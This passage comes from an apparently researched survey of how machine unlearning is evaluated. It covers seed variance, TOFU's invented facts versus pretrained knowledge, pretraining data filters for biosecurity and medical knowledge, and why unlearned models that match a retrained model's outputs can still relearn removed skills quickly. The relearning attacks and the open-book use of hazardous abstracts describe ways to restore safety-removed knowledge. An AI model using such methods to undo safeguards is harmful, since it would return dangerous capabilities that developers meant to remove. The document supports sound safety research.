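Repeating the unlearning on one original model reduces the variance from unlearning but not the variance from training. For one method, UNSIR, the training variance of accuracy on the forgotten class averaged about 38.6 and the unlearning variance about 22.9. With one original model and ten unlearning runs, the standard deviation of the average is √(38.6 + 22.9/10), or 6.4 percentage points, and even thousands of runs would lower it only to 6.2. With ten original models and one unlearning run each, it is √((38.6 + 22.9)/10), or 2.5 points.

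Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small experiment on TOFU's smallest forget set, with five original models made from the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. For some methods, including gradient ascent, forget quality varied across nearly the whole scale depending on the seed, so a paper that reported a single run could have presented the same method as a success or a failure.

The study mainly varied the original model, so it provides less evidence about how misleading a single reference model can be. In the image experiments, retrained models usually varied less than unlearned ones. Maini and colleagues compared their three reference models with one another and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. This is reassuring, though two of those comparisons used only the 40 questions that the forget sets had in common.

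Fine-tuning the small Llama model on TOFU took about ten minutes, so a researcher can easily train several reference models and measure how much they vary by chance. But all of them would start from the same pretrained weights. Models pretrained separately might differ more, and repeated fine-tuning can't measure that additional variation.

### Do the results carry over to facts from pretraining?

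Maini and colleagues list TOFU's use of fine-tuned facts as a limitation, which they accepted for control and lower cost. An invented author appears in 20 questions at the very end of training, while a real author may appear in thousands of documents, mixed with facts about other people, places and books. The two kinds of knowledge could differ in how the network stores them and how easily a method can remove them.

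The most direct evidence comes from models that process both images and text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real faces and landmarks that two such models knew from pretraining with invented ones taught by fine-tuning. When they applied NPO with identical settings, scores on the invented subjects fell sharply within the first pass over the data, while those on the real ones fell much more slowly. The difference was smaller on average across eight methods, partly because some methods barely worked and others destroyed the model.

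Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Fine-tuning adds a change to the pretrained weights, and a method that subtracts this change removes the new facts without harming anything the model knew before. (In TOFU, this would also erase the authors in the retain set.) Facts from pretraining have no earlier version of the weights to return to. If a method has to lower the model's score on them by γ, then the loss of other knowledge is at least:

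μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

K is the most the score can change per unit of distance the weights move, so the weights must move at least γ / K. μ describes how quickly other knowledge degrades as they move, and ε₀ allows for a small initial improvement. The loss is always positive if ε₀ is small enough. But the proof assumes that moving the weights in any direction eventually harms other knowledge in proportion to the square of the distance. Chew and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it is close to assuming that pretrained knowledge is entangled, which is the point in dispute.

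Experiments on text models suggest that the ranking of methods can also depend on whether a fact was learned in pretraining or fine-tuning. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared unlearning methods with knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts in a model's weights. Editing seemed to work better on facts from pretraining, while basic unlearning methods seemed to work better on facts from fine-tuning. A researcher who chose a method by its TOFU score might therefore choose the wrong one for removing pretrained knowledge.

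Neural networks tend to lose what they have learned when they train on something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *SoK* (2025), a survey, points out that this, rather than the unlearning method, could explain part of the drop in scores on TOFU and *MUSE*. One could check by training the original model on unrelated text for as many steps as unlearning took and measuring how many of the new facts it loses.

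However, *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) found that one method worked on both real knowledge from pretraining and 20 of TOFU's invented authors, so the two kinds of knowledge are similar enough for a single method to work on both. But the experiment measured success by accuracy on the targeted facts, which doesn't show whether the result was equally close to a retrained model in both cases. The evidence from Chew and colleagues has the same weakness, because they had no retrained model for the real faces and so couldn't know how far their scores should fall.

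The stage of training may also matter less than how a fact is connected to others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces a test on less prominent subjects from pretraining, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, which it chose because they have fewer links to other knowledge than Harry Potter does. In most comparisons between pretrained and fine-tuned facts, the pretrained facts were both learned earlier and better connected. Separating the two effects would require pretraining one model on a corpus that includes isolated, invented facts and a second model on the same corpus without them.

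On the present evidence, TOFU is a better guide to removing facts about private individuals than to removing dangerous knowledge. Maini and colleagues had in mind a person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Facts about such a person are probably about as isolated as those about an invented author, although the model may have learned them much earlier. Knowledge of virology is spread over thousands of texts and overlaps with the rest of biology, so success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method could remove it. The measurement flaws found in these experiments are safer to generalize, because too few questions, gibberish that passes a test and facts shared with the retain set would mislead a researcher whether the model learned the material in pretraining or fine-tuning.

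Some companies only need to remove data they used for fine-tuning. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its customers' records, and later has to delete one customer's records, can make the reference model by repeating the fine-tuning without them. If this takes ten minutes, the firm can use the new model and doesn't need an unlearning method.

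## How are models pretrained on filtered data built, and what do they know?

Fine-tuning experiments don't change pretraining, so they can't show what a model would learn about virology if its pretraining data left out the papers that worry biosecurity experts. To find out, researchers have to pretrain two models, an unfiltered model on a whole corpus and a filtered model on the same corpus without the text on that topic. Several groups published experiments of this kind in 2025 and 2026. None had a list of the documents to leave out, so they first had to build a filter, using a word list, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or both.

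### Finding 34 million documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that lacked the knowledge needed to answer WMDP's biology questions. They started from two collections of scientific papers that Li and colleagues had assembled with the benchmark, one of 24,453 papers on the sensitive topics and one of 66,360 on the rest of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues built their word list with Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights. They used it to extract technical terms that ordinary text rarely contains from 15,231 of the sensitive papers, and then to check each term again separately. They kept a term only if the sensitive papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The final list has 6,178 terms, some of them as broad as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". A program then searched 410 million pretraining documents and found two or more of the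 terms in 8.42% of them, about 34.5 million.

Many of those documents are harmless, so O'Brien and colleagues also trained a classifier to review them. They fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the web also contains lectures, news articles and exam questions. To cover these, the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in each form, and added web pages that Llama 3.3 had labelled.

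The classifier estimates the probability that each part of a document is about the sensitive topics. O'Brien and colleagues deleted the whole document if any part scored above 0.0105, because they preferred losing some harmless biology to letting sensitive text through. They also tried a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

### Strong and weak filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in a second stage called annealing. Half of the annealing text was scientific articles, encyclopaedia entries and worked exercises. They chose this mixture partly to raise WMDP scores, so that the unfiltered model would have some knowledge that filtering could keep a model from learning.

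The strong filter uses the word list alone and deletes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter works the same way in pretraining, but in annealing the classifier reviews the documents that the word list flags, and the filter removes 4.96% of the annealing documents. The two main filtered models were therefore trained on the same kind of text for the first 500 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model for which the classifier reviewed documents in both stages.

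Filtering shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less text might do worse on everything. The filtered models were therefore trained on slightly more than one pass of their corpus, to match the unfiltered model's total of 550 billion tokens. For the weak filter's annealing stage, O'Brien and colleagues replaced deleted documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had passed, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. This makes the comparison fairer, but the filtered model's corpus then differs from the unfiltered one by additions as well as deletions.

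The most compute-intensive version of the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. About two-thirds of that was for running Llama models to prepare the classifier's training examples. The difference is smaller in chip time. Filtering occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. But a developer can filter a corpus once and then train any number of models on it.

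### Why the longest answer scores 46%

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. This is probably because the question writers added detail to make the right answers strictly correct and put less effort into the wrong ones. A model can learn this pattern from exam questions on any subject, so a filter that removes virology won't stop the model from learning it.

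O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the four answer choices without the question, to find out how many questions a model could guess. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, whereas three independent random guesses would all be right on about 20. Llama 3.3, one of the three, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended before WMDP came out.

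Removing those 405 questions left 868, which O'Brien and colleagues call the robust set. Some of these can still be guessed. Llama 3.3 chose the correct answer to about 696 of the original 1,273 questions without being shown the questions. Subtracting the 405 leaves about 291 correct choices among the 868, or 34%, which is well above chance.

Their other correction was a cloze test, in which the prompt contains the question but not the choices. The researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length much as in TOFU's truth ratio, and the most probable answer counts as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options, so clues such as one answer being more detailed than the rest help it far less. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the choices (for example, those where one answer is "both A and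 C"), which left 1,076.

### What the filters removed

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU is an exam-style test, and the last three tests cover everyday physical reasoning, predicting the final word of a passage, and choosing a sensible continuation of a story.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
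| WMDP biology, 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| WMDP biology, robust set | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a page of running notes, O'Brien (2026) describes the filtered models as nearly at chance on this knowledge, which is true on the cloze test but not on the robust multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance and the filtered models score about 9 points above, so filtering removed only about half of the margin.

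These figures provide a target score for unlearning, which WMDP lacks. Suppose an unlearning method lowers this unfiltered model's score on the robust questions from 43% to 25%. By an output-failure score, this would be perfect forgetting, but the model would be about nine points below two models trained on very little text about the topic.

The filtered models may stay above chance because they still use clues in the answers, as Llama 3.3 could, because they work out some answers from general biology, or because they learned some from documents that the filter missed. A retrained model could also use the clues and general biology, so only the missed documents would make 34% the wrong target.

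Filtering could also have lowered the scores by removing so many biology exercises that the models had little practice with multiple-choice questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples screened with the word list. Both models gained about two points on the robust set and the gap between them stayed at ten points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

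Filtering did little damage on the other benchmarks. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered it. The weakly filtered model's seven-point lead on LAMBADA probably doesn't mean that filtering improves reading, because O'Brien and colleagues report both 47.1% and 51.9% for the unfiltered model in different comparisons. They also trained only one model per recipe, so we don't know how much these scores would change with a different training seed.

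O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models falsehoods. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and mixed the results into the annealing text. They found no convincing advantage over filtering alone, and training on these texts often raised WMDP scores. They guess that even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to exploit clues in the questions. If so, a small rise in a filtered model's WMDP score isn't good evidence that it has learned any of the missing facts.

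### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that doesn't know a fact may still be able to use it when the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the sensitive papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one multiple-choice question about each. An expert would already know the answer, and anyone else could easily find it in the abstract. The model sees only the question in the closed-book version of the test and also gets the abstract in the open-book version.

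The filtered models, like the unfiltered model, did well on the open-book version. They had learned enough language and general biology to find the answer in an unfamiliar abstract, but filtering had kept them from memorizing the facts themselves.

This weakens filtering as a safeguard, since many models can now search the web. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues played the problem down in a footnote, reasoning that a person with a search tool could find and read the papers without the model. O'Brien took this argument back in autumn 2026. He noted that AI agents speed up his experiments enormously even though he can write code himself, so a model's help can still be useful to someone with access to the same sources. He now worries that the paper was too optimistic about filtering.

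A reference model, though, should pass the open-book test. Retraining without some papers removes what the model learned from them but leaves its ability to use text it is given. An unlearned model that fails the test, as models do after circuit breaking, has lost an ability that a retrained model would have kept.

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models and training checkpoints, including the unfiltered model, several filtered ones, and versions with circuit breaking. They suggest using these to study unlearning. A researcher can download the unfiltered model, apply an unlearning method to it and compare the result with a filtered model, without pretraining either one. They did not release the text that the filters removed, to guard against misuse.

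### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a magazine article about water-saving farms mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter must either delete the whole article or keep that sentence. Models can learn from such short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents. They therefore tested a filter that works on single tokens.

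Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities even without filtering, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a substitute, while keeping the rest of biology. No existing dataset labelled each token as medical or not, so they made the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. They chose 600 medical features from Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them responded unusually strongly. They also labelled neighbouring tokens if any of the features responded to them at all, so that the label could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only the last word.

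Rathi and Radford used Gemma to label only a sample of text, because running it over an entire corpus would have taken too much compute. They then trained a much smaller classifier, with 224 million weights, to reproduce the labels. The classifier reads text in both directions, because the words before and after "virus" determine whether it belongs to medicine or to computer security.

They then compared three ways of using the labels. Document filtering, for which they trained a separate classifier, deletes whole medical documents. Token masking leaves medical words in the text but excludes them from the loss, so the model still gets "catheter" as context but isn't trained to predict it. Token removal excludes medical words from the loss too, and also replaces each one with a placeholder, which breaks some sentences.

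Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For models with 521 million parameters, they also varied the share of all tokens that the filters removed, from 3% to 50%. When filtering tokens and filtering documents worsened predictions of medical text by the same amount, filtering tokens worsened predictions of biology text less.

### Compute slowdown

A rise in a model's loss on medical text from, say, 2.5 to 3.0 is hard to interpret. Rathi and Radford convert the loss into an amount of computing power:

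compute slowdown = C ÷ C₀

C is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. If a filtered model took 1,000 units of compute to train, and an unfiltered model could match its medical loss with 10, the slowdown, C/C₀, is 100. To estimate C₀, Rathi and Radford train unfiltered models of several sizes, plot loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, and read off the compute at the filtered model's loss.

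For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The slowdown grew with model size under both kinds of filtering. Larger models learned more from the remaining text, but their knowledge of medicine fell further behind that of unfiltered models of the same size.

These slowdowns are easier to understand as the size of the equivalent unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford increased the training text roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grows with about the square of a model's size. A slowdown of 30 therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about √30, or 5.5, times smaller, with some 330 million weights, and a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to one with about 21 million. The latter is smaller than any model they trained, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending the line on the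 plot beyond their range. There is good evidence that the slowdown is very large, but 7,000 is less certain than the 30 for document filtering.

Compute slowdown measures how far behind the filtered model is at the end of pretraining, not how hard it would be to teach the model medicine later.

### What a model without medicine can do

Masking and removal directly prevent a model from learning to predict medical words, so loss on medical text may overstate how little it knows. Rathi and Radford therefore fine-tuned the largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on Indian medical entrance exams and American medical licensing questions. They matched the unfiltered model in science and other subjects outside biology, but the models with token filtering did slightly worse in biology.

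They also asked the models health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer. One model called bone cysts a type of bacteria, and another wrote fluently that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Document filtering reduced correct answers by less.

The filtered models could still recognise medical text. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to separate medical tokens from others, and it worked nearly as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one. But it had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models distinguish words seen in training from unseen words, which requires no understanding of medicine.

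This distinction is enough to teach a model to refuse medical questions. After fine-tuning to decline medical questions and answer others, the model pretrained with token removal declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model pretrained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The two filters targeted the same subject but produced models that behave quite differently, so "a model that never saw medicine" can describe more than one reference model.

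Filtering seems less reliable when the aim is to change what a model is willing to do. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful content in general, but O'Brien and colleagues found that models from that project did not consistently resist later harmful training better than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, whereas a fact about a virus is precise and comes from a small share of the corpus. This hypothesis is based on a handful of experiments with different models and filters. If it is right, filtered models are a more promising reference for unlearning knowledge than for unlearning behaviour.

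### Filtering at AI companies

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is the one controlled experiment Anthropic has published on its own training data. The researchers wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they made some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmful questions from WMDP and harmless science questions from MMLU. They then compared six ways of telling harmful text from harmless text.

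Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate but too expensive to run on a whole corpus, and a much smaller fine-tuned model did almost as well. Chen and colleagues also tried a combination of the two. To their surprise, it slightly raised the WMDP score of the model they pretrained on the filtered text, perhaps because the invented documents were too unlike real ones. Chen and colleagues chose the small model alone and pretrained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, drawing the filtered examples from a larger pool.

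WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33%, because they count only the part above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

By the same measure, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed about half the margin on the robust questions. Anthropic's filter caused no significant loss on code, prose, mathematics or general science at the threshold Chen and colleagues selected. But their unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge. They describe no correction for guessable questions and don't give the size of the models or the share of documents removed. The result supports the finding that a filter can lower scores on a dangerous topic without obvious damage elsewhere, but an outsider can't use these models as a reference.

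Other companies have disclosed less. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in its documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements from several developers and found that none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

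Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, gave a more specific account in October 2026 with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), an article on PyTorch's Korean forum, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from a later training stage, similar to annealing, and from the tasks the model practised on afterwards. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, and a version from before the removal scored 90.5%. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) adds that the new model still did better than its predecessor. Reuters covered the release in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), but O'Brien thinks the drop looks small for that headline.

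Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from the same pretrained network as the earlier Kimi K3, without repeating pretraining. That network had already learned from whatever its pretraining corpus contained about hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore not a filtered model in the sense of *Deep Ignorance*, and a researcher who used it as the reference for unlearning would be comparing two models that had both been trained on material about hacking.

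## If an unlearned model answers like one that never saw the data, has it forgotten?

Most researchers who have a reference model compare its outputs with the unlearned model's. But an unlearned model can match a retrained model's outputs almost exactly and still relearn the removed skill much faster, which means its weights hold something that the retrained model's weights lack. It is also hard to show that the outputs match, because a test with a fixed list of answers covers very little of what a model might write.

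### Matching on a few answers

TOFU's forget quality depends on one reworded true answer and five false ones per question. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, call such scores "reference-specific" because they rely on fixed reference answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU and then applied gradient ascent to the smallest forget set. Forget quality rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵. Yet when they asked about the parents of one supposedly forgotten author, the model still answered that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer, repeating its training answer word for word.

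Gradient ascent had brought the probabilities of the reworded answers close to the retrained model's, but the model still assigned high probability to the exact training sentences. When Cho and colleagues used those sentences in the test, forget quality fell to about 10⁻³¹. With 40 questions the test can't return a p-value below about 10⁻²³, so some of these figures must come from more data. Even 10⁻⁵ is far below the 0.05 threshold, so TOFU's test did fail this model, but the apparent improvement was misleading.

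Their alternative, FADE, compares everything the two models might answer. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P, Q) = sum over all answers x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose a retrained model, asked about an invented author's father, answers "videographer" half the time and "dermatologist" half the time, and an unlearned model gives the same two answers 90% and 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the two models' probabilities matched. Swapping the two models gives 0.37, and FADE adds the two directions to get 0.88. Cho and colleagues draw 100 answers per question from each model and calculate each answer's probability under both models. They also compare retrained models that differ only in their seeds, to see how low the score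 can realistically go.

None of the five unlearning methods tested on TOFU came close to that level. NPO levelled off well above it, and gradient ascent moved further away as it continued. Inverted hinge loss had nearly perfect forget quality on the largest forget set, but the resulting model answered the question about the father's profession by repeating the word "the". The retrained models, which had never seen that question, made similar, plausible guesses: videographer, dermatologist, massage therapist. All five unlearned models gave these guesses very low probabilities.

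Image generators showed the same pattern. When asked for an image in Van Gogh's style, models trained without such images consistently produced the same wrong style, with wavy brown and blue backgrounds. Two unlearning methods produced images with no particular style. A classifier counted 98% to 100% of these as successes because they didn't look like Van Gogh's work. But their FADE distances from a retrained model were 209 and 328, compared with 108 for the original model and only 1.9 between two retrained models.

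FADE is a better test of whether outputs match. Cho and colleagues also expect methods developed with it to better withstand attempts to restore the unlearned knowledge, but an experiment from a few months earlier gives reason to doubt that.

### Copying a model that never learned Korean

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when an unlearned model's outputs match a retrained model's as closely as possible. They used models small enough for them to pretrain, and built the training data so that they knew exactly which part taught the skill to be removed.

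| | Language task | Arithmetic task |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 million | 300 million |
| Skill to keep | English text | Addition and subtraction |
| Skill to remove | Korean text | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training data | 1 billion English tokens, 1 billion Korean | About 100 million tokens of all four operations and English |
| Retrained model's training data | 1 billion English tokens | About 100 million tokens of addition, subtraction and extra English |

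The arithmetic data mixed equations with short word problems about marbles and cookies. The original model solved about 87% of both kinds.

They then used distillation, training the original model (the student) to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the retrained model (the teacher). The loss was the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. The training text included the material to forget, so the student also learned how a model without Korean responds to Korean. As a control, they trained a second student the same way from random weights. In both tasks, both students' divergence from the teacher fell almost to zero.

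This approach is impractical for unlearning because it needs the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to replace. But it is close to a best case for any method that works by changing outputs.

Lee, Foote and colleagues then tested relearning by training both students and the teacher on the removed material and measuring how fast the skill returned. They trained each model for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic mixed with English. They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and checked progress every five steps. At each check they took the best result across the ten rates, to represent the most successful attacker.

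The student that started from the original model's weights recovered the missing skill quickly. The student that started from random weights recovered it slowly, at about the same rate as the retrained model. This held for both tasks and at every learning rate. The attack was strong enough that even the retrained model reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division, so the models differed in how quickly they learned the skill rather than in whether they could learn it.

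The control rules out the possibility that copying a teacher makes a model quick to relearn. Another possible explanation is that the first student had trained for longer, and a better-trained network might pick up any language faster. The control also makes this less likely, because in the language task it trained on about twice as much text as the retrained model but relearned Korean at nearly the same speed. A relearning test on a third language that none of the models had seen would settle the question.

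### How equal outputs can hide a difference

Many sets of weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose the last hidden layer of a network produces two numbers, called features, for a Korean sentence, and the output is a weighted sum of them. The features are (1, 0) in the retrained model and (1, 3) in the unlearned model, where the 3 comes from a remaining ability to read Korean. Both models have output weights of (2, 0), so both ignore the second feature and output 2.

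Now someone trains the last layer for one step to raise the output. The step adds a small multiple of each feature, say 0.1, to the matching output weight:

Retrained model: weights (2.1, 0), output 2.1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.1

Unlearned model: weights (2.1, 0.3), output 2.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.0

The unlearned model's output has moved ten times as far, although the two models were indistinguishable before the step. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, proved a general version of this. For two models that agree on a set of examples, they make a table for each model by multiplying together the features of every pair of examples. In the case above, with one example, the tables contain 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. The difference between the tables determines how far apart the outputs will be, in total, after one step on each example. The models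 still agree after every such step only if the tables are equal. The proof covers training that changes only the last layer, whereas a relearning test usually changes the whole network.

This affects the definition of approximate unlearning, which lets researchers measure distance between weights or between behaviours. The version with ε and δ limits how much the probability of any collection of models can differ between unlearning and retraining. If the limit holds for the weights, it also holds after any further training. For any collection of relearned models, let M be all the models that relearning would turn into a member of it. The definition already limits the difference in probability for M, so the same limit applies after relearning. If unlearned models relearn faster than retrained ones by more than chance would explain, their weights can't have met the condition with small ε and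 δ.

Similar outputs give no such guarantee. The student that began as the original model would satisfy a strict output-based definition of unlearning, but anyone with its weights could still quickly restore its Korean.

### Comparing activations with a retrained model's

Researchers can also look for leftover knowledge in a model's activations. They often compare two models' activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), because separately trained networks arrange their neurons differently and can't be compared neuron by neuron. For each model, they calculate how similar its activations are for every pair of images in a set. CKA measures how closely these similarities match between the two models, from 0 (no match) to 1 (complete match).

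Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, applied it to classifiers that had unlearned 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Some methods brought accuracy close to the retrained model's, but all of these left activations more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Letting the methods change only the last layer gave similar activations and accuracy, which suggests that the methods mostly change how the last layer uses the features and leave the features in place. Gradient ascent and two other methods produced models that resembled neither the original nor the retrained one.

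These similarities are hard to interpret on their own. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, so even after complete forgetting it might resemble the original more than any separately trained network does. Knowing how similar retrained models are to one another would help.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained ten classifiers of small images, leaving out one of the ten image classes. On images of that class, the similarity between pairs of retrained models mostly ranged from 0.78 to 0.84. They also ran a relearning test with only five images from the removed class and counted how many passes each model needed to reach 90% accuracy on that class.

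| Model | Accuracy on the removed class | Similarity to retrained models | Passes needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.58 | Not applicable |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 44–48 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.63 | 15–16 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | Did not relearn |

All four unlearning methods in the table made the model fail on the removed class but left its activations well outside the range of the retrained models. The SSD and POUR-D models then relearned the class faster than the retrained models did, though three of the ten retrained models and one of the three POUR-D models never reached 90% accuracy on it. The SCRUB model's quick recovery is weaker evidence that it had retained the class, because its accuracy on the other classes had fallen to 0% by then. Presumably it was assigning every image to the removed class.

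The Amnesiac model's activations were the least like a retrained model's, but it was also the hardest to teach. Low similarity can therefore come from damage too, so it doesn't measure leftover knowledge. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, relearning also deviated from the retraining standard in both directions. After the same 50 updates, unlearned generators of handwritten digits recovered less of the forgotten class than a retrained model did, while unlearned generators of celebrity faces recovered 1.3 to 1.5 times as much.

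An unlearned model may also lack features that a retrained model has. Dolgova and colleagues constructed an example in which a simple shortcut predicts the right label throughout the training data. A more complicated pattern predicts the right label in the retain set but the opposite label in a small forget set. They scaled the data so that these two effects cancel, and a network trained on all of it learns only the shortcut. A network retrained without the forget set relies on the pattern, however small the forget set was. Because the original model never learned the pattern, an unlearning method that only erases what the model learned can't reproduce the retrained model.

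They looked for a similar mismatch in real image classifiers after removing 20% of the training data. To test how well the features worked for another task, they froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The retrained model scored 90.3%. The original model, with no unlearning, scored 89.7%, which matched the best of the eight unlearned models and beat most of them. The worst scored 75.5%. On the flower images, the original was also missing slightly fewer of the retrained model's features than any unlearned model was.

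### Starting again from an unlearned teacher

The student with random weights had learned to match the retrained model's outputs without picking up any hidden knowledge of Korean. As a possible remedy, Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore tried the same distillation with an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher, since a developer can make one without retraining.

They made teachers with RMU, with gradient ascent plus training on the retain set, and with maximum entropy, which trains a model to give every token equal probability on forget-set text. In the language task, maximum entropy raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss of about 12.45 that a model would have if it gave equal probability to all 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while the loss on English hardly changed.

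With all three methods, the distilled students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the retrained model. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. A student can learn whatever knowledge is still in its teacher's outputs, and the RMU teacher still solved about 7% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1% for the maximum entropy teacher. It had also lost more of its ability to add and subtract.

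Distilling into a new network costs about as much as pretraining it. To reduce the cost, they tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of random weights:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 in the unlearned model and a noise value of 0.3 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.218. At these settings the damage comes mostly from shrinking the weights. When α and β are both 1, the result is a new random network. Lee, Foote and colleagues call the whole procedure UNDO. They distil the unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy recovers at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the skill it is meant to keep, or has seen the whole pretraining corpus once.

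Robustness here is the share of the gap between the unlearned and retrained models that UNDO closes. If relearning brought an unlearned model to 90% accuracy, a retrained one to 50% and the UNDO model to 70%, robustness would be (70 − 90) / (50 − 90), or one half. Damaging the model more made it more robust but required more training to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the retrained model's robustness with 60% to 80% of the training steps. That count excludes running the teacher, which adds about a third to the compute per token by the usual rule of thumb.

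The main saving may be in labelling, because the researchers needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data to make the unlearned teacher, whereas retraining requires someone to identify all the text to leave out. Lee, Foote and colleagues call their retrained model "data filtering", but Korean text is much easier to identify than text about virology.

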